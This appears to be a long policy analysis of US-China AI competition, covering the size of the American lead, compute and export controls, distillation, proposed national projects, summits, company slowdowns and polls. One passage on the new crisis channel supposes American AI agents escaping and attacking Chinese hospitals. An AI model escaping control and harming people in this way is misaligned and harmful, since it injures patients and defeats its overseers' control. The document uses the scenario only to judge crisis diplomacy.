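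The two governments would also need a way to settle disagreements. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how to monitor compute and threaten to destroy it, but includes almost nothing on how governments would decide which uses to allow. Suppose China wanted to raise the capability limit and the United States believed the next models would be unsafe. If talks failed, each country's main remedy would be to destroy the other's data centres and lose its own in return, which is far too drastic for an ordinary dispute.

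Mutual vulnerability could also make a crisis worse. The plan would put Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that this treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than as independent states. More importantly, nuclear deterrence relies on weapons that can survive an attack, and these data centres could not. In a false alarm, each side would have a reason to strike before it lost the ability to. Unlike the sabotage threatened under MAIM, this danger would come from both countries deliberately making their data centres easy to destroy.

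A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement complains that the scenario leaves out the possibility of the American government taking over the AI companies. The reader argues that a government frightened enough to make a deal with China would not leave superintelligence in private hands, and that politicians could easily promise a takeover once voters feared AI. Plan A would give governments a great deal of control without a takeover, so a deal would not have to lead to one. But the forecasting workshop's 34% estimate for a government-led project is high enough that the plan needs to cover what would happen to the agreement if the American government started one.

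## How large the American lead is and what it rests on

Amodei would let American companies slow down only as far as their lead over China allows, and Plan A would have the United States give up that lead. To judge either proposal, a government needs to know how large the lead is. Most independent estimates from the past year put it at six to eight months for publicly released models. Other measures range from a near tie to an American advantage of more than a hundred to one, mainly because they count different things.

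### Why the measures disagree

A lead in months is the time between the release of an American model and the release of a Chinese model that matches it. Two models rarely have the same score, though, because scores jump from one release to the next. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 describes three ways to estimate the gap. Suppose the best American model scores 100 in January, its successor scores 110 in July, and a Chinese model released in October scores 104. The gap is nine months if measured from the January model, which scored just below the Chinese one, and three months if measured from the July model, which scored just above it. A straight line between the two American scores reaches 104 in mid-March, which makes the gap about six and a half months.

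A gap in points can also jump while the gap in months barely changes, because a much better American model raises the top score on the day it comes out. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average, and 8 points behind on its index, which combines many tests into one scale. The top score has been rising by about 15 points a year, and at that rate 8 points is more than six months of progress. This comparison is a rough guide to China's position, since Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models.

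The American lead looks smallest when it is measured as a percentage difference in performance. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts it at 2.7%. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October the Chinese state newspaper China Daily reported about 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Such figures depend heavily on how hard the tests are. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) gave the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the same problems from a high-school mathematics contest, and both solved 96%. When the task was to rewrite programs in another language, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%, a difference that an average over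 many easy tests would hide.

CAISI deals with this by treating models as students and test questions as exam questions of varying difficulty. A model of capability θ solves a question of difficulty δ with probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates each model's capability and each task's difficulty from the full table of results, then converts capability to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. On a task that DeepSeek would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93% of the time.

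CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models, whereas the tests in DeepSeek's own report suggested about two. CAISI's figure is more believable, even though CAISI is an American agency and might like to find an American lead. It chose its tests before it saw the results, included some that no company could have trained on, and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a public test to check that it was running the model properly.

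In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the best public American models at designing web pages. Axios covered the release under the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later UK AISI and CAISI (2026), in *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, reported that the model was far behind at hacking, which matters much more than web design to someone worried about military power. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average, and the best American models got through 28.5. On 41 known flaws in the software that powers the Chrome browser, it never took full control, while the best models did so about 20 times.

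### The latest figures

Epoch AI has the longest record, and every model at the top of its index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models were seven months behind on average up to the end of 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the best Chinese model of June matched an American model about six months older. *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) found that in September Western experts generally put the lead at around six months.

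The most recent comparison looks worse for China. The Chinese entrepreneur 祁 (2026) reports in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* that the testing firm Artificial Analysis scores Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47. The firm had changed its tests in late October, adding more real software engineering, scientific research and private questions. Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth in the world under the old tests and ranks twelfth under the new ones.

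| Date | Measured by | Chinese models compared with American ones |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to end of 2025 | Epoch AI | 7 months behind on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro about 8 months behind |
| June 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 about 6 months behind overall, 4 in hacking |
| September 2026 | Experts cited by Volz and Metz | Around 6 months behind |
| December 2026 | Artificial Analysis, cited by 祁 | 47 points against 65 |

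It is unclear whether the lead is growing. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that the Chinese lag could reach nine months. A week later, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that Kimi had matched an American model within 93 days. This would put China about three months behind only if the American model was the best available when it came out.

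All these figures exclude models that companies have not released publicly. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and in CAISI's tests it scored 57% at building software exploits, compared with 38% for the company's best public model at the time. The American lead may therefore be longer than a comparison of public models shows. Chinese companies could also be holding models back, since Anthropic observes that they have begun to keep their best ones private.

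China may be ahead in how many people build on its models, but American companies have far more revenue to pay for the next ones. By March 2026, developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models, the largest such family on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026). Chinese companies earn little from this popularity. *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) gives annual revenue of $105 billion for Anthropic and OpenAI together and about $11 billion for six leading Chinese companies.

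### What the compute figures count

Anthropic's case in May 2026 rested mainly on chips. It said that Huawei would produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. It also said that the United States could have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector, and that this could support a lead of 12 to 24 months.

The Huawei percentages match an analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), which multiplied the number of chips each company would make by the power of each chip. CFR assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. These assumptions are generous to Huawei, since Tom's Hardware cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis of only 200,000 to 300,000 chips in 2025. Huawei's share falls even as its output doubles because Nvidia's output and the power of Nvidia's chips are growing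 faster.

CFR does not sell AI, but it argues for keeping export controls. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, from the university research centre Perry World House, similarly finds that Huawei's 750,000 newest chips would amount to less than 1% of the computing capacity that its American competitors produce.

Anthropic attributes the elevenfold figure to "one study", and makes it conditional on tighter restrictions. Other estimates are both higher and lower.

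| Source | What it compares | American advantage |
|---|---|---|
| CFR | Nvidia's and Huawei's output in 2026 | 25 times |
| Institute for Progress, cited by Hudson Institute | All American output and Huawei's in 2026 | 43 to 111 times |
| IFP (the Institute for Progress) | Compute made in 2026, with no exports to China and no smuggling | 21 to 49 times |
| RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) | Total compute capacity in 2025 | About 10 times |
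| AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* | Advanced chips in each country in 2024 | 5 times |

The largest numbers compare what each country makes in a year, while the smaller ones compare what each country has. China's stock includes chips it bought before the controls, bought legally since, or smuggled. Existing stock matters more for the next model, and annual production matters more in a race that lasts several years. An elevenfold lead is plausible for the compute China can use today, but it would understate the American advantage if the United States actually cut off China's supply.

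Anthropic gives no calculation for the lead of 12 to 24 months, but it can be roughly checked. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, so a country with a tenth of its rival's compute and equally good methods would be 12 months behind. An elevenfold advantage in compute would give a lead of about 12 and a half months, near the bottom of Anthropic's range. For a 24-month lead, the United States would need about 100 times China's compute.

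The actual gap of six to eight months is shorter than a tenfold advantage implies, so Chinese companies seem to make up four to six months in some other way. Part of the explanation is that they use compute more efficiently. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking came out three months after GPT-5 and scored only 5 points lower, and Epoch AI estimates that it took about a sixteenth of the compute, although Epoch's compute figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Chinese companies may make up the rest by copying.

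### Whether export controls defeat themselves

The United States has not followed the policy that Anthropic wants. In December 2025 President Donald Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China. IFP (2026) estimated that the resulting rule could permit exports of up to a million chips, which would give Chinese laboratories about four times as much computing power as China could make that year. In November 2026, according to a Reuters headline listed by CFR, a congressional committee said that officials had approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips in six months. If all of these were H200s and reached China, the country's new compute would rise from 1% or 2% of American output to between 5% and 9%, and the American advantage in new chips would fall to between 11 and 22 times.

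Opponents of the controls think that the restrictions push China into building an industry it would otherwise have lacked. Dossier's *How The Biden Administration Built China's AI Industry* notes that Huawei now reports more than four million developers using its chip software, up from almost none three years earlier. DeepSeek's engineers worked with Huawei before releasing V4, and analysts expect Nvidia's share of the Chinese market, once 66%, to settle at 8% or less. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* puts China only one generation behind in high-bandwidth memory, which advanced AI chips need. In 2026, a Chinese company is shipping the kind of memory that its South Korean competitor shipped in 2024.

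Supporters of the controls reply that Beijing was already trying to replace foreign chips. Anthropic notes that China's main industrial programmes began years before the controls. IFP expects Beijing to keep requiring Chinese buyers to use domestic chips whatever the United States sells. On this view, American chips would add to China's supply without weakening Huawei. CFR says that Huawei's manufacturer cannot get the equipment to make more advanced chips, and that even a hundredfold rise in production by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's output.

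Both sides of the debate over export controls could be right over different periods. There is strong evidence that the controls limit China's compute now, but the growth of Huawei's software suggests they may also help a competitor that will matter in the 2030s. If superintelligence is three years away, China's shortage of compute matters far more than the future competitor. If it is 15 years away, the United States could lose its advantage because of the controls. Someone who uses short timelines to justify a race should therefore also favour the controls, while someone who expects superintelligence later has less reason to want either.

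### How a lead leaks

Companies lose some weights to theft and publish others themselves. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of a model that scored about 10 points below GPT-5, which it released two days later. At the usual rate of progress, that gap is about eight months. Anyone in China could therefore download an American model that trailed the leading one by about as much as Chinese models usually do.

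Distillation is slower than theft but easier, since it needs only the better model's answers. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories use thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect them, and quotes a state-owned Chinese outlet that called distillation the "back door" their business depends on. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. This makes sense because a distilled model learns only from the answers it is trained on, and American companies block many requests for help with cyberattacks. Distillation may therefore close the commercial gap but leave much of the military gap.

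American companies are now trying to stop distillation, which 祁 thinks will force their Chinese competitors to rely on their own data, chips and methods. The Trump administration also restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models in 2026, according to American Action Forum, a policy institute. If distillation explains much of China's progress, the gap should widen over the next year. The latest Artificial Analysis scores fit that prediction, but they are poor evidence for it because the tests changed.

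Ideas spread through published research and through people. Most Chinese laboratories publish their code and weights, so American companies can learn from them too. Export rules cannot stop researchers from taking what they remember to a new employer. The number of AI researchers moving to the United States has fallen by 89%, according to the report on Stanford's AI Index. As a result, fewer people might take American secrets home, but the United States also gains less foreign talent.

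Chips also leak to China. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in the 15 months to June 2025, at prices typical of AI servers, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Stewart calls the discrepancy consistent with smuggling, though not proof of it. The $3.2 billion difference would have bought between 21,000 and 40,000 servers at $80,000 to $150,000 each. In a separate case, American prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China.

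Much of the leakage is legal. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on American chips in South-East Asian data centres. The controls then covered chip sales but not rentals, though American Action Forum says they have since begun to cover cloud services. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that China also buys large numbers of advanced chips legally and remains the largest market for chipmaking equipment. Stopping smuggling would therefore close only part of the gap.

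### What a single project could add

Stanford's AI Index puts American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion in a year, 23 times the Chinese figure. The American total exceeds the $244 billion a year that the government would spend on a hypothetical AI Manhattan Project in Epoch AI's 2025 study. However, not all of the private investment pays for chips, and the Chinese figure excludes state funding.

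IFP expects American companies to produce the equivalent of 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026. If each sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second, together they could perform about 6 × 10²⁸ operations in 100 days. That is about half of the 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations in Epoch AI's hypothetical training run, without government funding. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for training Grok 4, a large American model released in July 2025, is 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

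No company could devote all its chips to one run, because it needs them to serve customers and to test new ideas. A national project could take chips away from both uses, but it would lose the revenue that pays for more chips and the experiments that produce better methods. A more realistic merger would combine the companies' chips and go on using them much as before. The gain would then depend on how large a share the biggest company already had. With effective compute growing tenfold a year, it would be roughly:

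| Share held by the largest company before the merger | Increase in its compute | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 2 times | 3.6 months |
| One third | 3 times | 5.7 months |
| One fifth | 5 times | 8.4 months |

A merger could therefore provide a one-time gain of as much as the whole present lead. Moving staff and joining incompatible systems could easily use up several months of that gain. China could also pool its own computing power, and it has already started. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes a national network, launched in 2022, that is meant to pool computing power across the country. If both countries tripled the compute of their best project, the lead would stay the same.

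### How many months of caution the lead could pay for

A country that is seven months ahead can stop for seven months, or work at half speed for 14, before its rival catches up. Either way, it reaches a given level of AI seven months later than it otherwise would have.

The calculation changes if the rival slows down too. This is likely if it distils American models, because it has less to learn from when Americans stop releasing better ones. The last column of this table assumes that the rival's progress falls to 80% of its normal speed.

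| Lead | Full stop | Half speed | Half speed, with the rival at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 8 months | 13 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 14 months | 23 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 24 months | 40 months |
| 24 months | 24 months | 48 months | 80 months |

Amodei wants an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability, and the present lead is too short to provide it. American companies could gain one extra year by working at half speed for two years. With a lead of seven months, they would still be ahead at the end only if China's rate of progress fell by more than a fifth. Tighter controls on chips and distillation might achieve that, but nobody has measured how much of China's progress depends on either. Lifland thinks alignment needs many years, which even a 24-month lead could not provide unless China also agreed to slow down.

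A government would also have to keep some of the lead in reserve, because it could not be sure how long the lead was. The two estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro were six months apart, even though anyone could download the model. If officials planned a seven-month pause when the true lead was four months, they might not discover their mistake until a Chinese model had overtaken theirs.

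## What governments, companies and voters have done so far

By December 2026, neither Washington nor Beijing had announced a single project to build superintelligence. The American government talked about a race but left the work to competing companies. China spent heavily on AI, mostly under plans to put it to use. What governments do is better evidence of their intentions than what they say, although much of it fits more than one explanation.

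### The proposal for a national AGI programme

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI. Its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) recommends that Congress let the government sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and fund them. It also recommends that the defence secretary give the AI industry's supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority in American defence purchasing. A manufacturer with too few transformers for all its customers would then have to supply the AGI programme first.

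Neither measure would merge the companies, and the commissioners referred to companies in the plural. They gave no budget or deadline and did not mention alignment or allies, although in the same list they suggested working with "key international partners" on quantum technology. In her *Opening Statement* (2024), the chairman, Robin Cleveland, said that the commissioners had approved the report unanimously, but they voted on all 32 recommendations at once, so the vote does not show how strongly each of them supported this one.

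Congress has not created the programme, and the commission's later proposals look more like the coalition strategy. In the public part of its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025), the commission proposed tracking devices for advanced chips and a rule letting Chinese customers rent the best exportable chips through the cloud but not buy them. It also called for a national goal for quantum computing by 2030, but did not repeat its call for an AGI programme. One recommendation, on competition with China in advanced technology, is classified, so the commission may not have dropped the idea.

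In November 2026 the commission made 30 more recommendations, which Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) summarises. Those on AI include independent security checks before anyone uses Chinese open-weight models in critical infrastructure, and a requirement that exporters of advanced AI chips to China certify that the sales do not use up manufacturing capacity the United States needs. The *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) lists Michael Kuiken, who had promoted the AGI programme in 2024, as the commission's vice chair.

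### Stargate and the Genesis Mission

People often describe two American programmes as the beginning of an AI Manhattan Project. OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank, the software company Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX announced the first, Stargate, at the White House in January 2025. They said they intended to invest $500 billion over four years in data centres for OpenAI. That averages $125 billion a year, about half of what Epoch AI assumed for a national project. But the money is private, the government does not direct the training, and OpenAI's competitors build their own data centres.

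The second, the Genesis Mission, is a government project. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data and use them to train AI for research in fields such as energy and materials. The order compares the project to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. But its purpose is to speed up science, and the leading AI companies are partners in it while they continue to train their own general models.

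Neither programme meets the forecasting workshop's definition of a government-led project, because neither gives the government control over training the most advanced models. The programmes could still make a later project easier, since the government would already have secure computing sites and working relationships with the companies.

| | Who trains the models | Who pays | The government's control over the most advanced training |
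|---|---|---|---|
| The commission's 2024 proposal | Companies with government contracts | Congress | Depends on the contracts |
| Stargate | OpenAI | Mainly private investors | None beyond ordinary law |
| Genesis Mission | National laboratories and their partners, for science | Mainly the government | None outside its own platform |
| Super Intelligence Force | Nobody | No training budget announced | No stated powers |

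### Trump's Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) explains that Trump has tried to rename AI "super intelligence", so the term in the task force's name refers to AI in general. The task force will coordinate federal work to keep the United States in the lead, and will consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and the operators of critical infrastructure.

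The other members named in that announcement were the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The group reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff. These people could organise a national project if the president wanted one, but *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (The News International, 2026) notes that Trump had not explained what powers they would have.

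A few days earlier, Trump had chosen voluntary cooperation with AI companies over government control. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 29 September the heads of the top AI companies signed an accord with him on the safety of advanced models. According to the Associated Press, the companies would in effect police themselves under the accord. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them.

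Trump's own statements on AI that autumn were mixed. In September he called warnings about AI safety a "hoax". In early November, according to Reuters, he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation". He was most consistent about wanting to stay ahead of China, and the accord suggests that he hoped to do so without a single project.

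### Proposals to nationalise or prohibit

Some people have called for government ownership. Charles Jennings, a former head of an AI company, argued in Politico in 2023 that nationalisation was the only way to control AI. Such calls have not become government policy. Even the politicians most alarmed about superintelligence have mostly proposed restricting companies rather than taking them over.

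Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went furthest, introducing the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and set up a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason objected in November that it would make some of today's AI illegal. By then Casar was prioritizing a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. That ban is easier to defend because it targets the intelligence explosion itself, but companies already use AI throughout their research, so a court would have to decide how much human involvement was enough. Neither version has become law. An American ban could not stop Chinese laboratories, so its supporters need either an agreement with Beijing or an argument that the United States would reduce the danger by stopping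 alone.

Milder bills have struggled too, although they require Congress to agree on far less than a national project would. Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September, while Florida went to court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. Baird (2026) calls Congress unprepared in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* and wants a bipartisan commission like those that followed the Cold War and the attacks of 11 September 2001. Baird would also put independent reviewers inside the companies immediately.

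### What the allies do together

The allies cooperate most closely on chips. The Netherlands and Japan have restricted sales of advanced chipmaking equipment since 2023, which makes the American controls much harder to evade. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, an agreement to secure the supply of minerals, chips and other inputs for AI. The first signatories included Japan, South Korea, Britain, Australia, Israel and Singapore. Members promise to coordinate, but they do not pool their chips or vote on how anyone uses them.

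The governments do some safety work jointly. Ten founding members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, set up a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. The joint British and American test of Kimi K3's hacking skills shows that two governments can examine a model together and publish one result within days. But testing a finished model is much easier than sharing control over one in training.

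There is no comparable arrangement for building models. OpenAI has announced Stargate data centres in Norway and the United Arab Emirates, but hosting a data centre does not give a country a say in what the company trains there. The Emirates are also not a democracy, so at least some of this cooperation is based on money and electricity rather than Amodei's idea of a democratic coalition. US restrictions on foreign access to Anthropic's best models would be hard to reconcile with a joint project if they applied to allies.

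The present alliance therefore resembles option 3, in which companies compete behind shared barriers to outsiders, far more than it resembles MacAskill's international project. The Dutch and the Japanese already supply what he thinks would give them bargaining power, but they have used it to support American policy and have received no votes over American AI in return.

### Two readings of China

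In 2017 the Chinese government set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In 2024 it created a fund of 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, for the chip industry. It is also trying to pool computing power across the country, and Alibaba has said publicly that it aims to build superintelligence. These facts are consistent with a race to superintelligence but also with ordinary industrial policy, since a government that wanted only factories, exports and independence from American suppliers would do much the same.

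China's more detailed plans favour the second explanation. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets for adoption, including more than 70% use of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. China has no public target date for superintelligence and no known equivalent of the crash programme that players faced in RAND's Two Moonshots exercise. This supports Rendall and colleagues' doubts that China is racing to build superintelligence.

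Chinese companies' habit of publishing their model weights is harder to interpret. A country that expected superintelligence to bring a decisive advantage would be unlikely to give away its best work. But the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that publishing the weights was a state-backed strategy to make the rest of the world dependent on Chinese AI, and that Chinese companies had begun to make money from it. The committee compared this with the spread of cheap equipment from the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE, which American networks kept buying after Congress warned against it in 2012.

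If the committee is right, China is competing hard, but for customers and influence, and an American project to reach superintelligence first would do little about that. The report's first recommendation, to build an American alternative to China's open-weight models, addresses the problem more directly, because the committee found that the United States had none that matched them on price and performance. Anthropic pointed out that Chinese companies have begun to keep their best models private. This is more worrying evidence of a race, although a company might do the same just to charge for its models.

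Chip spending is weak evidence of China's goal, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that China is secretly sprinting towards superintelligence, and that heavy spending on chips is 90% likely if it is and 80% likely if it is not. Seeing the spending should raise the analyst's estimate only to 33%. Now suppose that leading researchers from several Chinese companies moved to one secure site and stopped publishing. If that were 40% likely during a sprint and 5% likely otherwise, seeing it should raise the estimate from 30% to 77%. Not seeing it should lower the estimate only to about 21%, because a secret project might stay hidden.

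The same reasoning applies to Beijing's view of Washington. Chinese analysts can see Stargate, the Genesis Mission, the chip controls and an intelligence chief in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force". A cautious official could easily mistake these for the early stages of a national project. A government that is not racing today could also start within weeks of a frightening discovery, using chips it had bought for something else.

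### China's proposals and the summits with Trump

In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, to coordinate rules and help poorer countries use AI. Asia Times (2026) reports that a year later China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South. These offers may appeal to countries outside Amodei's coalition, which would otherwise wait for Americans to share the benefits of AI. They are also a way for China to build a bloc. Beijing has not offered to let foreigners inspect its most advanced AI training, so the offers are stronger evidence that it wants influence than that it is willing to slow down.

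The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk directly. Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and Xi Jinping visited Washington for three days in September. Fudan University (2026) described the May meeting as bringing AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, written by a group of specialists, was less certain about what the new channels would achieve.

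At their September summit, the United States and China agreed that officials would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting due by November, and that the two countries would open a communication channel for serious AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). It was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but that the summit brought no major breakthrough.

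If a swarm of American AI agents escaped and attacked Chinese hospitals, the sort of emergency Mazarr worries about, a quick call over this channel might persuade Beijing that it was an accident. But the channel does not limit what either country trains, and a government that received such a call would have no way to check the caller's claim.

*China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) contrasts Trump's dismissal of fears that AI could threaten humanity with Xi's remark that the technology must develop under human control. Xi's remark doesn't commit China to anything, and a country that is behind has an interest in calling for restraint. Still, American supporters of a race might expect the opposite from a rival determined to win one. The distrust is mutual. Asia Times found that Chinese state media and commentators were claiming Washington had asked for the AI talks because it feared China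 was gaining the upper hand.

### How the companies answered Amodei

Within a day of Amodei's call for a slower pace in September 2026, the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed with him. Connor Martin, a former Treasury official, explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* why the companies might still not slow down. He thinks they see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell after the calls for restraint. Investment in AI could reach 2.5% of American GDP in 2027, so a real slowdown would also hurt the wider economy.

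OpenAI then pledged to slow down and paused the training of its most capable models, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said safety concerns would delay the share sale. These steps are better evidence than the statements of support, because they cost money. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic would also hold back new frontier models from general release until its filters against misuse were better. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

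Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of its length. A small effect is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its competitors can carry on as before. At that ratio, one company would have to delay training for more than 14 years to postpone the danger by a single year. The ratio would not hold for that long, but the estimate shows why Amodei wants an agreement among all the companies. The delay is more useful as evidence that a leading company will accept some disadvantage, and it could make a competitor more likely to promise the same.

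Companies that agree to slow down also risk antitrust claims. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety. Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for an exemption.

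The suit does not establish that the companies coordinated, since each could have had its own reasons for agreeing with Amodei. But it exposes a weakness in having several competing companies: they may be breaking the law if they agree to slow down together, even though any one of them may legally slow down on its own. A single project would have no domestic competitor to agree with, which favours a merger, though the merger itself would need approval or an exemption. Congress could solve the problem more simply by passing safety standards that applied to everyone.

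### What Americans tell pollsters

Surveys have generally found more support for caution than for speed.

| Pollster and date | Sample | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | About 1,000 Americans | Use the American lead to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, through safety restrictions and testing, or build as fast as possible to get a decisive advantage over China | 50% to 23% |
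| Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, spring 2025 | More than 3,000 American adults | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even with fewer rules | 80% to 9% |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 American adults | When, if ever, developers should build superhuman AI | 64% said not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never; 5% favoured fast development without regulation |

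The AI Policy Institute and the Future of Life Institute both campaign for stricter rules, which may have influenced how they worded their questions. The Gallup result is harder to dismiss on these grounds, because Eric Schmidt founded the Special Competitive Studies Project to strengthen America's position against China. All three surveys predate the alarm of September 2026, so they may understate current concern.

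The first option in the 2024 poll combined an American lead with restraint. People who chose it may have wanted the United States to stay ahead and then use its position to stop everyone, which is close to Amodei's view and far from a treaty between equals. Support for safety rules also doesn't imply support for government ownership. Gallup asked people to choose between rules and speed, and someone who wanted strict rules for five private companies could still strongly oppose a single government project.

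The Gallup question also mentioned slower development but not the possibility of falling behind China. A person could accept slower development but not falling behind. The American lead is only six to eight months, so a government that slowed down for a year without an agreement would probably be asking voters to accept both.
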